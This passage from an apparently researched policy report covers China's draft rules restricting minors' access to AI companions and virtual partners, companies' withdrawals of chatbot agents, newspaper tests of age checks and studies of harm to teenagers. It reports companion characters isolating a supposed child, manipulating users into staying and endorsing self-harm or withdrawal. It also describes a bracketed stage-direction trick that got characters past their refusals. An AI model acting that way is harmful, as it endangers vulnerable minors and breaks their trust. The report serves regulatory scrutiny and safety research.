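The State Council proposal that the CAC published on 18 September would not set a number of minutes either. It would divide services by age and make the minors' mode compulsory for a large group of children. Xinhua's *China drafts guidelines to strengthen online protection for minors* (2026) reports more than 200 million internet users aged 6 to 19, some of whom are adults.

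| Service | Under 16 | 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual partner or relative | Banned | Banned |
| Service that induces addiction | Banned | Banned |
| Social networking with strangers | Banned | Banned, unless they live mainly on their own earnings |
| Broadcasting a livestream | Banned | Not banned by the proposal |
| Games, videos, watching livestreams, other social networking | Only in minors' mode | Minors' mode encouraged |
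| AI that may affect a minor's cognition | Only in minors' mode | Minors' mode encouraged |

Zheng Ning, a law scholar at the Communication University of China, explains the age threshold of 16 in China Daily's *Draft regulation aims to shield minors online* (2026). Under the Civil Code, people aged 16 or 17 who live mainly on their own earnings count as having full legal capacity, while younger children generally lack the maturity to deal with online abuse and irrational spending. The proposal applies this exception only to networking with strangers, so a 17-year-old factory worker could meet strangers online but still couldn't have a virtual intimate relationship.

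Zheng supports the ban on virtual relationships partly because they may lead to addiction and irrational spending. But the September proposal lists that ban separately from the one on inducing addiction, so a company couldn't defend a virtual girlfriend by showing that teenagers rarely chatted with it for more than ten minutes.

If the authorities decide that an AI friend may affect cognition, it would probably have to stay in minors' mode for a 15-year-old. The proposal doesn't define "affect cognition". For users from age 16, it would only encourage the mode. The companion rules have no such cut-off, so a 17-year-old might be able to leave minors' mode in a video app but not in a companion app, unless the CAC changes one of the texts.

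Article 4 of the proposal would forbid services that induce addiction in minors, and Article 8 would forbid algorithms that induce emotional dependence, addiction or excessive spending. Article 8 is more precise, since it would apply directly to a model that has learned to make a child feel guilty. But the proposal's heavy fines cover Article 4 and not this part of Article 8, which would fall under the penalties in other laws. A regulator who wanted a large fine would therefore have to argue that the service as a whole induced addiction.

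Those fines are far larger than the ones in the companion rules, which are capped at 200,000 yuan. Under Article 18 of the proposal, a company that had earned at least 1 million yuan from a breach would forfeit that money and pay a fine of one to ten times the amount. Companies that had earned less would pay between 100,000 and 1 million yuan, and the managers responsible would each pay between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. In serious cases the authorities could close the app or revoke the company's licence.

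The proposal also gives duties to others besides the provider. Device makers would have to build in controls over hours, length of use and content, and guard against users bypassing them. Companies would register their minors' modes with the provincial regulator, which would check the filings every year, and platforms with very large numbers of minors would report on how the mode was used. Schools would have to tell parents if their child seemed to be developing an addiction. Parents would have to help turn the mode on and regulate their own internet use, and a neighbourhood committee, a school or a parent's employer could reprimand those who neglected their duties.

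A provider would need to be able to identify minors. The fines in Article 18 would apply to one that lacked this ability, even if the authorities had found no child with a virtual partner. The fines could also apply if a provider recognised a minor but did not switch the service to minors' mode when required.

If a provider wrongly restricted an adult and ignored a justified appeal, the authorities would first order it to correct the mistake. They would fine it between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan only if it refused or the case was serious. Missing a child could cost a company much more than wrongly restricting an adult, so companies would have good reason to set their software to flag too many people.

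## How companies responded when the same ban took effect for AI companions

Between 30 June and 15 July 2026, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance removed AI characters from their main chatbots. Adults lost access too, although the companion rules that took effect on 15 July allow adults to have virtual partners. Specialised companion apps mostly stayed open and tightened their age checks, which journalists could often get past.

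The AI companion ban is the closest there has been to a test of the ban in the digital human draft, because the wording is almost the same. But it took effect alongside rules on dependence, data and security assessments that protect users of all ages, so nobody can tell how companies would have responded to the ban alone.

### The withdrawals

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance called the feature "agents" (*zhinengti*, 智能体) in their respective chatbots, Yuanbao, Qianwen and Doubao. According to *多平台宣布下线AI对话智能体功能* (Southern Metropolis Daily, 2026), Doubao's users could name an agent, give it a role, and choose its voice or clone their own. Qianwen offered many ready-made characters. Some agents played lovers and others were closer to tools, so the companies closed more than their companion services.

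| Date in 2026 | Service | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | MoMood | The companion app suspended operations to fix compliance problems |
| 28 May | EchoMe | A district regulator in Hangzhou said it had pressed the companion app to leave the app stores |
| 30 June | Yuanbao (Tencent) | Agents closed |
| 14 July | Miaoshi (NetEase Cloud Music) | The whole companion app closed |
| 15 July | Qianwen (Alibaba) | Agents closed, and users lost access to their chat histories |
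| 15 July | Doubao (ByteDance) | Agents closed, but users could save their histories until 15 October |

ByteDance gave users 12 days' notice. Beijing News found in *告别“赛博恋人”？* (2026) that people could still talk to existing agents on Doubao and Qianwen on the afternoon of 15 July. Doubao closed the feature shortly after seven that evening and Qianwen late at night, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026).

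Sixth Tone says Doubao users had three months to migrate their data to Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app. But according to the notice, as reported in Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI情感陪伴新规施行在即* (2026), users could only view and save their own records and create new agents on Maoxiang. Anyone who wanted to keep an existing character apparently had to rebuild it by hand.

One woman told China News Weekly that she had cloned the voice of her boyfriend, who died in a car accident in late June (*“擦边”，一夜终结*, 2026). She learned of the closure four days after finishing the agent and said it felt like losing him again.

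Article 20 of the companion rules requires providers to notify users before ending a service, or to publish a notice promptly if they can't. It sets no minimum notice period and doesn't mention refunds. Beijing News found a complaint from a self-described minor who had paid for a custom companion on another app, which then restricted its romantic characters without warning. The ban makes no exception for characters a child has already paid for, so the app had to restrict them, but the user had reason to complain about the money.

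### What a breach costs

A provider does its own security assessment and sends the report to the provincial internet regulator. Article 22 requires an assessment for launches, major technical changes, services that reach one million registered or 100,000 monthly active users, and services that may endanger national security or the public interest. The regulator can also demand one at any time. According to シティユーワ法律事務所's translation, the report must cover how the provider handles training data, emergencies and complaints, and whether it has fixed serious problems that regulators pointed out. Provincial regulators review the reports every year and can order a new assessment or inspect the company's premises.

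The thresholds are low for a popular app. In December 2025, Xingye had 4.6 million monthly active users and Maoxiang had 4.7 million, according to tracking-firm figures cited in Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Rules to Regulate AI ‘Boyfriends’ and ‘Girlfriends’*. Both totals were more than 45 times the monthly threshold.

The penalties in the two texts are almost the same:

| | Companion rules, Article 30 | Digital human draft, Article 24 |
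|---|---|---|
| Initial response | Warning or public criticism, and an order to correct the problem; the authorities may also halt new registrations | Warning and an order to correct the problem |
| Refusal to correct, or a serious case | Order to stop the service, with a possible fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Possible suspension, with a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Danger to life or health, with harmful results | Fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan | Fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan |

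MiniMax's Xingye and its overseas version, Talkie, earned $18.75 million in the first nine months of 2025, or about $69,000 a day, according to prospectus figures quoted in Beijing Daily. The maximum fine of roughly $30,000 is less than half a day's revenue. Losing both apps for a month would cost MiniMax about $2 million in revenue, though a Chinese order would stop only Xingye.

The caps in Article 30 apply only where no law or administrative regulation already sets a penalty. A company that mishandles children's data could instead be fined under the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases. App stores must also reject, suspend or remove apps that break the rules.

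The digital human draft's fines could do more harm because its duties also cover individuals who publish virtual humans. If Article 24 applies to them, a 50,000 yuan fine could ruin a student financially, though it would hardly affect ByteDance.

### Why adults lost the feature too

The companies have said very little about their reasons. ByteDance's notice cited a "product function adjustment", and NetEase's customer service called the closure of Miaoshi a normal business adjustment. Southern Metropolis Daily's account of Alibaba's notice gives no reason. The changes to Doubao and Qianwen were set for the day the rules took effect, so a coincidence is hard to believe, but the explanations in the press come from people outside the companies.

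A person who works in AI content safety told Southern Metropolis Daily that the large companies had not finished their new security assessments and closed the agents in the meantime. That would explain the timing of the closures, but it fits less well with the companies' plans to delete users' agents and histories, which look like preparations for a permanent exit.

Other experts attribute the closures to the number of characters users had made. Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute of AI law in Beijing, says in Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) that the companies worried that agents built as tools might acquire an emotional memory and turn into companions during long conversations. They couldn't check every agent for this, so they closed the feature. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, likewise told Science and Technology Daily, in *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026),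 that the closures were closely connected with agents' long-term memory and fixed roles.

Still, ByteDance lets users create characters on Maoxiang, so the difficulty of checking them can't be the whole explanation. A compliance researcher suggested to Southern Metropolis Daily that ByteDance was isolating the risk, so that Doubao could carry on if a regulator suspended Maoxiang. This explanation fits ByteDance's behaviour best, since the company stayed in the companion business and sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang. It is less helpful for explaining what Tencent and Alibaba did, because their notices, as the press reported them, didn't direct users to a sister app.

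The ban on virtual partners for minors was probably not enough by itself to make the companies withdraw. ByteDance could have used an age check to limit Doubao's agents to adults. But it would still have had to monitor them for signs of dependence, respond to emergencies and take responsibility for characters written by users.

Revenue probably also affected how companies responded. Xingye and Talkie brought in 35.1% of MiniMax's revenue, while agents were a side feature of Doubao and Qianwen. One companion company told Southern Metropolis Daily that it planned no major changes beyond stricter compliance.

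The robot maker UBTECH went further than the ban requires. It sells its lifelike humanoid robots, which start at 119,800 yuan, only to adults, but it still told Southern Metropolis Daily that they offer companionship and are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners".

### Where the users went

Beijing Daily found many users discussing how to move their characters' personalities to another app, and sometimes how to get around the new app's limits. They most often mentioned Maoxiang, Xingye, Zhumengdao and Yuni Neko (芋泥Neko). Some companies bought advertisements to attract people leaving Doubao and Qianwen. Sixth Tone reports, without giving numbers, that several chatbots saw an influx of users and began requiring identity checks.

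For a teenager the move could make things worse. Doubao is a general assistant that happened to include romantic characters, while romance is a large part of what the companion apps offer. How safe the move was depended on the new app's age checks and its minors' mode, which differed widely in the first days, according to Beijing Daily and, for MoMood's minors' mode, Southern Metropolis Daily:

| App | Identity check for new users who say they are adults | Minors' mode |
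|---|---|---|
| EVE | Yes | None, as the app accepts only adults |
| MoMood | Yes, with name and identity card number | English practice and emotional guidance only |
| Xingye | Not at sign-up | Few characters, guardian's details required, closed from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. |
| Maoxiang | Not at sign-up | Characters visible, but none the reporter tried would open |
| Zhumengdao | Not at sign-up | 40 minutes a day, a break reminder every 15 minutes, spending capped at 200 yuan a month |

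Zhumengdao sorts minors into three groups: under 8, 9 to 15, and 16 to 18. The middle group straddles the consent threshold of 14.

The checks did affect some teenagers. One who had registered as under 18 told Beijing Daily that the setting could not be changed afterwards. The characters the teenager had long talked to had stopped replying and disappeared from the profile page.

Adults noticed changes as well. By August, users were complaining that their characters had become colder, asked empty questions and lost track of the story, according to Beijing News. Some suspected that the companies had made the basic version worse to sell upgrades. People in the industry blamed both how the companies had adjusted to the rules and the apps' existing business model.

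### Whether minors still got through

Southern Metropolis Daily tested ten companion apps shortly before the rules took effect (*AI拟人化新规前夜*, 2026). All ten had a minors' mode, but only two checked whether a user was a minor. One, talkmaker, asked at registration whether the user was over 18 and required a name and identity card number from those who said yes. The other, Zhumengdao, asked for identification after the reporter wrote "I'm a 12-year-old pupil". Most of the remaining apps required only a phone verification code, and one, Pengpeng (怦怦), let users start a romance without an account.

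The reporters then switched on the minors' modes and asked characters to become their parents, siblings or partners. None of the ten apps blocked all of these relationships. Three blocked requests for an AI father or mother, but a Maoxiang character agreed to be "dad" and told the supposed child to confide only in him. Requests for an older brother or sister succeeded more often, perhaps because the apps' filters treated these words as ordinary forms of address.

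Some characters turned down a romance at first, saying that the user was too young or that they hardly knew each other. The reporters got around this by adding a stage direction in brackets saying that time had passed and the two had fallen in love. On several apps, the character accepted this as part of the story and continued as the user's partner. The filters checked individual requests, not how the relationship developed, and the user's earlier admission of being a minor did not cause any app to stop.

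These results predate the rules by a day, so they are a baseline. Maoxiang seems to have changed quickly. Two days after the newspaper reported on the obliging "dad" character, Beijing Daily couldn't open any of the characters it tried in the app's minors' mode. On Zhumengdao, a "praise simulator" had agreed to be the reporter's partner and demanded a promise of fidelity. Beijing Daily found the same character among the few still open to children aged 9 to 15, but didn't report whether it still accepted romance.

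A month later, Beijing News tested eight apps. Two required an identity card number but no face match. The ninth-grader with four accounts had passed such a check using her father's, mother's and sister's identity numbers. On the other six apps, users could skip the minors' mode prompt by pressing "I understand". One app's age menu started at 18, so a 13-year-old could not enter their real age, which seems to conflict with a duty to identify minors.

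The minors' modes also promoted purchases. In the mode where a character had called the reporter "husband", the reporter received three offers of extras that cost virtual currency in 11 exchanges. One was a look at the character's secret cards for about 3.50 yuan.

In mid-September, Fujian Daily's *莫让未成年人迷失于AI情感陪伴* (2026) described much the same gaps. One app asked about age only after the user typed an obvious phrase such as "doing homework", and a minor could still get past the question. Fujian's consumer council also found online sellers offering "AI lover" services, including role-play and everyday chat, for a few yuan to several hundred. A child who bought one might never see a companion app's age check.

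The newspapers' tests show that, two months after the ban took effect, a determined teenager could still find an AI partner without much technical skill. But the newspapers chose their own apps and Beijing News didn't name its eight, so the tests can't be used to estimate what share of minors got through or whether that share fell.

### Enforcement before and after July 2026

Before the companion rules, regulators mostly dealt with companion apps by summoning the companies that ran them. In a summons (*yuetan*, 约谈), officials call in a company's legal representative or senior manager and tell the company what to correct. Shanghai's regulator summoned Zhumengdao's operator in June 2025. Less than a year later, Southern Metropolis Daily tested several companion apps, including Zhumengdao, and found that users could skip their youth modes and that characters made sexual suggestions. Article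 29 of the companion rules still lets officials summon companies, and Article 30 now lets them threaten consequences if a company ignores the summons.

Developers had already faced much harsher penalties under criminal law. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of the companion app Alien Chat to prison, one of them for four years, for producing obscene material for profit. They appealed. The case concerned pornography, not relationships with minors, but it gave managers reason to fear prison as well as fines.

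The CAC began a campaign against misuse of AI in April 2026, and by 26 June Shanghai had removed more than 14,000 agents that broke the rules, Southern Metropolis Daily reports. EchoMe left the app stores after the newspaper's investigation and had not returned by 21 July. Because these steps came before the companion rules took effect, some of the companies' caution in July may have been a response to the campaign.

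On 20 July the CAC announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online. According to Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026), the first stage's targets included AI characters with harmful personas and suggestive dialogue. In the second stage, officials were to examine how users enter and leave minors' modes, whether those modes contain addictive features, and whether app stores' sections for minors offer unsuitable apps. These are close to the weaknesses the newspapers found. In a separate notice, published by People's Daily Online in September (*中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作*, 2026), the CAC opened the second stage of the April campaign and again listed harm to minors.

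No fine or suspension order under Article 30 seems to have become public by early December. Local regulators may have acted without publicity, but the visible results are corrections, removals and voluntary closures. Some violations were easy to find. Southern Metropolis Daily reported that after 15 July the app Miaowu (喵呜小手机) had an identity check but still offered sexualised characters, including one described as a 16-year-old girl. When Beijing Daily called the number Xingye had published for reporting harmful content, a recording said the line was out of service.

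## Evidence on AI companions and harm to minors

The proposed ban would forbid virtual partners and relatives for minors but leave virtual friends legal, implying that partners and relatives are more dangerous to minors than other AI characters. No study appears to have tested this on minors. There is better evidence that many minors talk to AI about their feelings, that some struggle to stop, and that companion apps have responded badly to distressed teenagers in tests. Most of the experiments used adults, and they found some short-term relief from loneliness and little average harm over a few weeks.

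### How many minors confide in AI

Chinese media often cite a survey by the China Youth and Children Research Center, a state research institute. When the companion rules took effect, Xinhua reported that more than 20% of minors in the survey wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people.

*Large number of Chinese students using AI tools, nationwide survey finds* (Zou, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 8,500 pupils in seven regions between June and August 2025. More than 60% had used AI, and nearly one in five used it regularly. Over 35% chatted with AI or shared their feelings with it, and 46.4% said they would rather talk to AI than to a real person when upset.

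央视新闻 uses milder Chinese wording for the 20% figure, saying that the minors "tended towards" (*qingxiang yu*, 倾向于) chatting only with AI. This could describe a child who prefers the chatbot but still has friends. None of the three reports quotes the question or the answer choices given to pupils.

The reports also don't say whether the 20% is a share of all pupils or only of those who had used AI. Zou puts the share who use AI for homework at 71%, which is more than the 60-odd per cent who had ever used it, so that figure is probably a share of users. If the other answers have the same base, and exactly 60% of pupils had used AI, the shares of all pupils are much smaller:

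| Answer | Reported share | Share of all pupils if only AI users answered |
|---|---|---|
| Would rather talk to AI when upset | 46.4% | 28% |
| Chats with AI or shares feelings with it | 35% | 21% |
| Tends to want to chat only with AI | 20% | 12% |

Even 12% would be a lot of children. If these percentages do refer to the same group of pupils, more of them preferred AI when upset than had ever chatted with it about anything personal, so some were stating a preference rather than describing a habit. The reported questions are also about AI in general, so a pupil who complains about a teacher to a homework assistant would count. The survey therefore can't show how many minors use a companion app, let alone how many have a virtual boyfriend.

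Sun Hongyan, who led the survey, told Zou that rural pupils whose parents are away are more likely to become dependent on AI. The headmaster of a rural school in Hunan said that many of his pupils use AI tools on their grandparents' phones. An app that relied on phone numbers to check age would classify these children as adults.

Surveys of US teenagers give very different figures depending on what they count. The Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) found that 64% of teenagers use chatbots and about three in ten teenagers use them daily. Pew's next report, *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), found that only 12% had got emotional support from them. Yet according to the nonprofit Common Sense Media, nearly three quarters had used an AI companion at least once (Michigan Public, *Most teens have used AI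 to flirt and chat*, 2025). Its definition of a companion is broad. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) explains that it includes ChatGPT when a teenager uses it to talk about their day.

Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Nearly nine in ten used AI and about one in four used it daily, according to Local News Matters. Zimmermann's *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency* reports that many of the daily users said going without it would be hard. This is a sign of dependence, though a child may miss the homework help more than the companionship.

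In a survey of 13- to 18-year-olds described in Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026), 56% believed that AI companions can think or understand, but 77% rejected the idea that companions can feel. Most would therefore learn little from a reminder that a companion is a machine.

### Experiments with adults

Because chance decides who gets a companion, a randomised trial can show whether companions make people lonely, whereas a survey can't rule out that lonely people seek them out. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group chatted with Replika, a popular American companion app, for three weeks while another played word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial found no overall effect on loneliness or social health among its 183 participants.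 Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

The trial is decent evidence that a few weeks with a companion does not make the average adult much lonelier, but it is weaker evidence about the people regulators worry about. With about 90 people in each group, it could easily have missed a small effect, and an average near zero could result from benefits to some users and harm to others. The participants also talked to Replika because the researchers asked them to, and someone who seeks out an AI partner may use it very differently.

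*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), which is mostly about risks, also cites experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Feeling heard by the companion explained part of the relief.

The largest trial with a clear benefit tested a support tool, not a companion app. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 977 university students aged 18 to 32 to an AI-based programme, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. The AI programme reduced anxiety more than either alternative, and the advantage was still present three months later. A chatbot designed for support can evidently help young adults, but the trial provides no evidence about the effects of chatbots designed to be romantic partners.

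In a much-cited survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, 30 said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Around 90% of the students were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. The survey had no control group, and nobody can check what those 30 students would have done without the app. But their accounts deserve the same weight as the accounts of harm below, which have the same weakness.

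### What happens over a year

Someone could feel better after each conversation with an AI companion but still see less of their friends and become lonelier over time. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. Folk and Dunn suspect that easy but shallow conversations with AI crowd out more rewarding ones with people. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people completed at least one survey but only 979 completed all four. The researchers didn't control who used chatbots, so some other change, such as a divorce, could have made people both lonelier and keener to talk to AI.

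*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) analysed the public Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users from the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app. It compared them with similar users to separate Replika's effect from other influences. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the users wrote more about relationships afterwards, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Statistical matching can't remove every difference between the groups. A person may install Replika just as their life starts to go wrong, and people who post about the app may differ from users who don't.

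Researchers disagree about whether lonely people gain or lose the most from AI companions. A Stanford study of Character.AI users linked companions to greater loneliness among people with few social ties, according to ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026). But *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which the link between companion use and higher well-being was strongest among the loneliest. Differences in the apps, the countries or how people used the companions could explain the conflict.

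None of these results should be applied directly to a 13-year-old. The short-term relief probably carries over, since teenagers report it too, but the reassuring result of the three-week trial is much less transferable. Adults have usually had friendships and perhaps a marriage to compare with an AI partner, while a teenager may be learning from it what a partner is like. Kim and colleagues note that younger adolescents are also more likely than older ones to attribute human qualities to chatbots.

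### Studies of teenagers

The most relevant longitudinal study followed Chinese adolescents. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, reports that anxiety and depression in these teenagers predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence on AI did not predict worse mental health. The distressed teenagers turned to AI partly to escape and partly for social contact. The study covered all kinds of AI, including voice assistants, so it could have missed harm specific to companion apps. The finding still weakens any case for a ban that relies on a correlation between AI use and depression, since the depression may have come first.

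Most other studies of adolescents measured everything at a single point in time. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, for example, found that adolescents who reported emotional abuse were also more anxious and more dependent on AI. Children who are abused at home may turn to AI for comfort, which would produce this pattern even if the AI did no harm. The pattern still helps identify which children are likely to become dependent.

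Some teenagers describe becoming dependent on AI companions. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed 318 posts by Character.AI users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using the chatbots for support or creative play. Some later described strong attachment, distress when they stopped and relapses after they tried to quit. They also reported lost sleep, worse school results and strained relationships. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) found similar themes, as well as accounts of emotional support, in a wider set of Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers.

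These posts are good evidence that the problem exists, but they don't show how common it is, because teenagers who use AI companions casually have no reason to post about it.

In a survey of 3,466 US adolescents, also cited by Nagata and colleagues, over 60% of respondents had used conversational chatbots, and 47.1% reported at least one harm related to them. Some said a chatbot had encouraged self-harm (14.7%) or suicidal thoughts (13.0%), with higher rates among younger adolescents. These figures depend on what respondents remembered and on what they took "encouraged" to mean, and nobody compared their answers with chat logs. The figures cover general chatbots as well as companions.

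Kim and colleagues ran one of the few experiments with minors. They recruited 284 pairs of parents and children in the United States, with the children aged 11 to 15, and registered their plans in advance. Each participant read two conversations in which a pupil complained to a chatbot that classmates had ignored their ideas. One chatbot used a "relational" style, with lines such as "I care". The other gave similar advice but mentioned that AI has no feelings. The children rated both on scales from 1 to 5:

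| Rating | Relational chatbot | Transparent chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likability | 4.39 | 3.78 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. The chatbot's style had its largest effect on ratings of closeness, where it accounted for about a quarter of the variation left after the researchers allowed for other factors. For the other ratings, it accounted for 4% or less.

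Of the children who stated a preference, 66.8% chose the relational chatbot and 13.8% chose the transparent one. Those who preferred the relational style had poorer family relationships and were more anxious. The gap in anxiety was substantial, at about 6 points on a scale where 10 points is one standard deviation, but only about 35 children preferred the transparent chatbot.

A few changes of wording can make a child feel closer to a chatbot without making the chatbot noticeably more helpful, and the children most drawn to it may be those with the least support elsewhere. But the children read a script instead of chatting, so the experiment measured first impressions and not dependence. The relational chatbot also spoke as a friend, which the ban would allow.

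The evidence on social skills is even thinner. Nagata and colleagues cite experiments in which a single conversation with a flattering AI made people surer of themselves and less willing to accept responsibility in a conflict. The effect could matter for a teenager who had such conversations every day, but that is an extrapolation. 央视新闻 interviewed the mother of a four-year-old who, after three months with an AI app, wanted to leave nursery early because the AI was more fun than the other children. She blamed its unfailingly gentle tone, which no parent can match. Researchers don't seem to have followed children long enough to see whether AI companions make them worse at dealing with people.

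### How companion apps answered distressed teenagers

In an audit, a researcher poses as a teenager and records a chatbot's replies, so the results don't depend on which teenagers choose to use the app. In one audit, published in 2025 by the psychiatrist Andrew Clark and cited by Nagata and colleagues, nine of ten companion and emotional-support chatbots backed a depressed adolescent's plan to withdraw from other people and talk only to AI. That was the worst result among the six harmful proposals Clark put to each bot. Overall, the bots endorsed the proposals in 19 of 60 cases.

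Nagata and colleagues add that companion chatbots often failed to recognise references to suicide. Judging by the Maoxiang "dad" character, Chinese apps can encourage isolation too.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes another audit, of six companion apps, in which characters used emotional manipulation to keep users who said goodbye in the conversation. 辛, 沈 and colleagues (2026) say in *我们还是理性人吗？*, a Fudan University report on American companion apps, that the more coercive replies sharply increased engagement but also made users feel manipulated. Pleas like those in the Xiaolu example are therefore a real commercial practice, though the users in this research were adults.

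Audits are the strongest evidence for regulating companion apps because they don't depend on anyone's memory or mood. They show what an app can say but not how many children hear it, and a company can change its model the following week. They also support the ban on intimate relationships less well than some of the other rules, because a virtual friend that tells a depressed 14-year-old to stay in her room is as dangerous as a virtual boyfriend that does so, but the ban would cover only the boyfriend.

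### The Character.AI lawsuits

Tong Lihua cited suicides of minors abroad in support of the draft. The best-known such case is that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google.

Garcia's complaint, as 辛 and colleagues summarise it, alleges that the boy had long, intimate conversations with the app's characters from 2023 onwards and repeatedly told them of his despair and suicidal intentions. She alleges that the app neither offered him crisis help nor alerted his parents, and that in their last exchange a character replied affectionately instead of trying to stop him. She also alleges that the company deliberately made its characters seem human, and that many of them insisted they were real people when users asked.

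The company argued that a chatbot's output is protected speech and that product liability doesn't apply to its app because the app is a service. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to treat the output as protected speech at that stage and let the product claims proceed. Character.AI and Google settled the case and four related lawsuits in January 2026 and promised new safety features for users under 18. The settlement ended the case without a finding, so no court has decided whether the app caused the boy's death. 辛 and colleagues go too far in treating the settlement as the company accepting substantive responsibility.

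A similar lawsuit concerns ChatGPT, a general assistant. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in California in April 2025, allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in his ChatGPT conversations for self-harm and that the company did nothing. OpenAI answers that he had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, got around its safeguards and also found information on other websites. If the parents are right, a chatbot can contribute to a death without simulating an intimate relationship. The case had not gone to trial as of July 2026.

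These cases can't show how often companions lead to suicide. Because 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, many who die by suicide will have used one even if chatbots have no effect on the suicide rate. Estimating the effect would require comparing the suicide rate among companion users with the rate among similar teenagers who don't use them, and nobody seems to have done this. Nagata and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not point to direct causation of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The complaints are more useful for showing how safeguards may fail. The main problem described in both the complaints and the audits is that characters often stay in role when a teenager is in danger.

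### Partners and relatives compared with other roles

In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether a companion's role matters. They collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities, extracted 8,207 interactions with AI companions and sorted them into ten roles, such as romantic partner, soulmate, coach and guardian. They then looked for six signs of behavioural addiction in the users' descriptions.

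Posts about AI romantic partners were often linked with using the AI to manage one's mood (38%) and with strong attachment (15%). But disruption of daily life, including damage to relationships and personal goals, appeared more often in posts about AI coaches (25%) and guardians (19%).

This is a problem for the ban, which would prohibit virtual partners but allow virtual coaches. The study casts doubt on the idea that a romantic role reliably identifies the most harmful companions. It doesn't establish that coaches are more dangerous, because someone whose life is already in disorder has a reason to look for a coach, and the researchers inferred the signs of addiction from posts without examining anyone. The posts also weren't specific to minors.

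Research on romance with AI companions mostly involves young adults, who are close in age to older minors. Most participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) thought their AI partners had been good for them. One calmed down before an exam after messaging her companion, and another said hers had helped her take her medication. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), which draws on diaries and interviews with 16 young adults, is more negative. It describes features that work together to "manufacture intimacy" with the user. The diaries recorded the chatbots' exact words, so that evidence doesn't rest on memory. Neither study compared AI partners with virtual friends.

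Researchers have studied virtual relatives even less. The "guardian" in *Frictionless Love* is the nearest equivalent, but a guardian may be a protector unrelated to the user. No study here compares a virtual mother or brother with an unrelated character, although the ban treats relatives as strictly as partners.

Researchers could test the effect of an AI companion's role by giving several groups of users the same model and changing only whether it acts as a friend, a romantic partner or a sibling. They could hardly assign virtual romantic partners to 14-year-olds, but a trial with 18- to 20-year-olds would address the question much more directly than any evidence available now.

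### Visible avatars compared with text

The draft also assumes that visible figures need their own rules. *If I Can See You* (2026) reviews research in which gaze, gesture and other features of virtual agents and robots affected warmth, trust, how much people disclosed and whether they wanted to interact again. A companion with these features could plausibly create a stronger attachment, but according to the same paper, less is known about how a body matters when users already have a close relationship with the companion.

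Some evidence suggests that avatars can influence adolescents. In an experiment cited by Nagata and colleagues, adolescents took more risks when an avatar encouraged them to and fewer when it discouraged them. The reported comparison was between two kinds of avatar, so it can't show whether the same advice in plain text would have worked as well.

Results so far suggest that a chatbot's voice does not have a large effect on users. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) cites a four-week randomised trial that compared text with two kinds of voice and found no significant effect on loneliness or on time spent with real people. The 981 participants were adults using ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. The paper says the effect of adding a visible figure still has to be tested, and presents software for testing it, which attaches an avatar to a commercial voice AI without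 changing the AI's words or voice.

No one has run that experiment, so there is no direct evidence that an animated companion is worse for a teenager than a text-only one. The Setzer case is the closest to what Tong described, but it involved an app built mainly around text chat, and it is doubtful that the draft's definition of a digital virtual human would have covered that app.

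## Arguments for and against a complete ban

No study has shown that virtual partners and relatives harm minors more than virtual friends do, so the case for banning them can't rest on measurements alone. It depends on four premises:

1. Minors easily become attached to an avatar that plays their partner or relative.
2. Such an attachment damages their real relationships or their safety.
3. Safeguards short of a ban don't protect them well enough.
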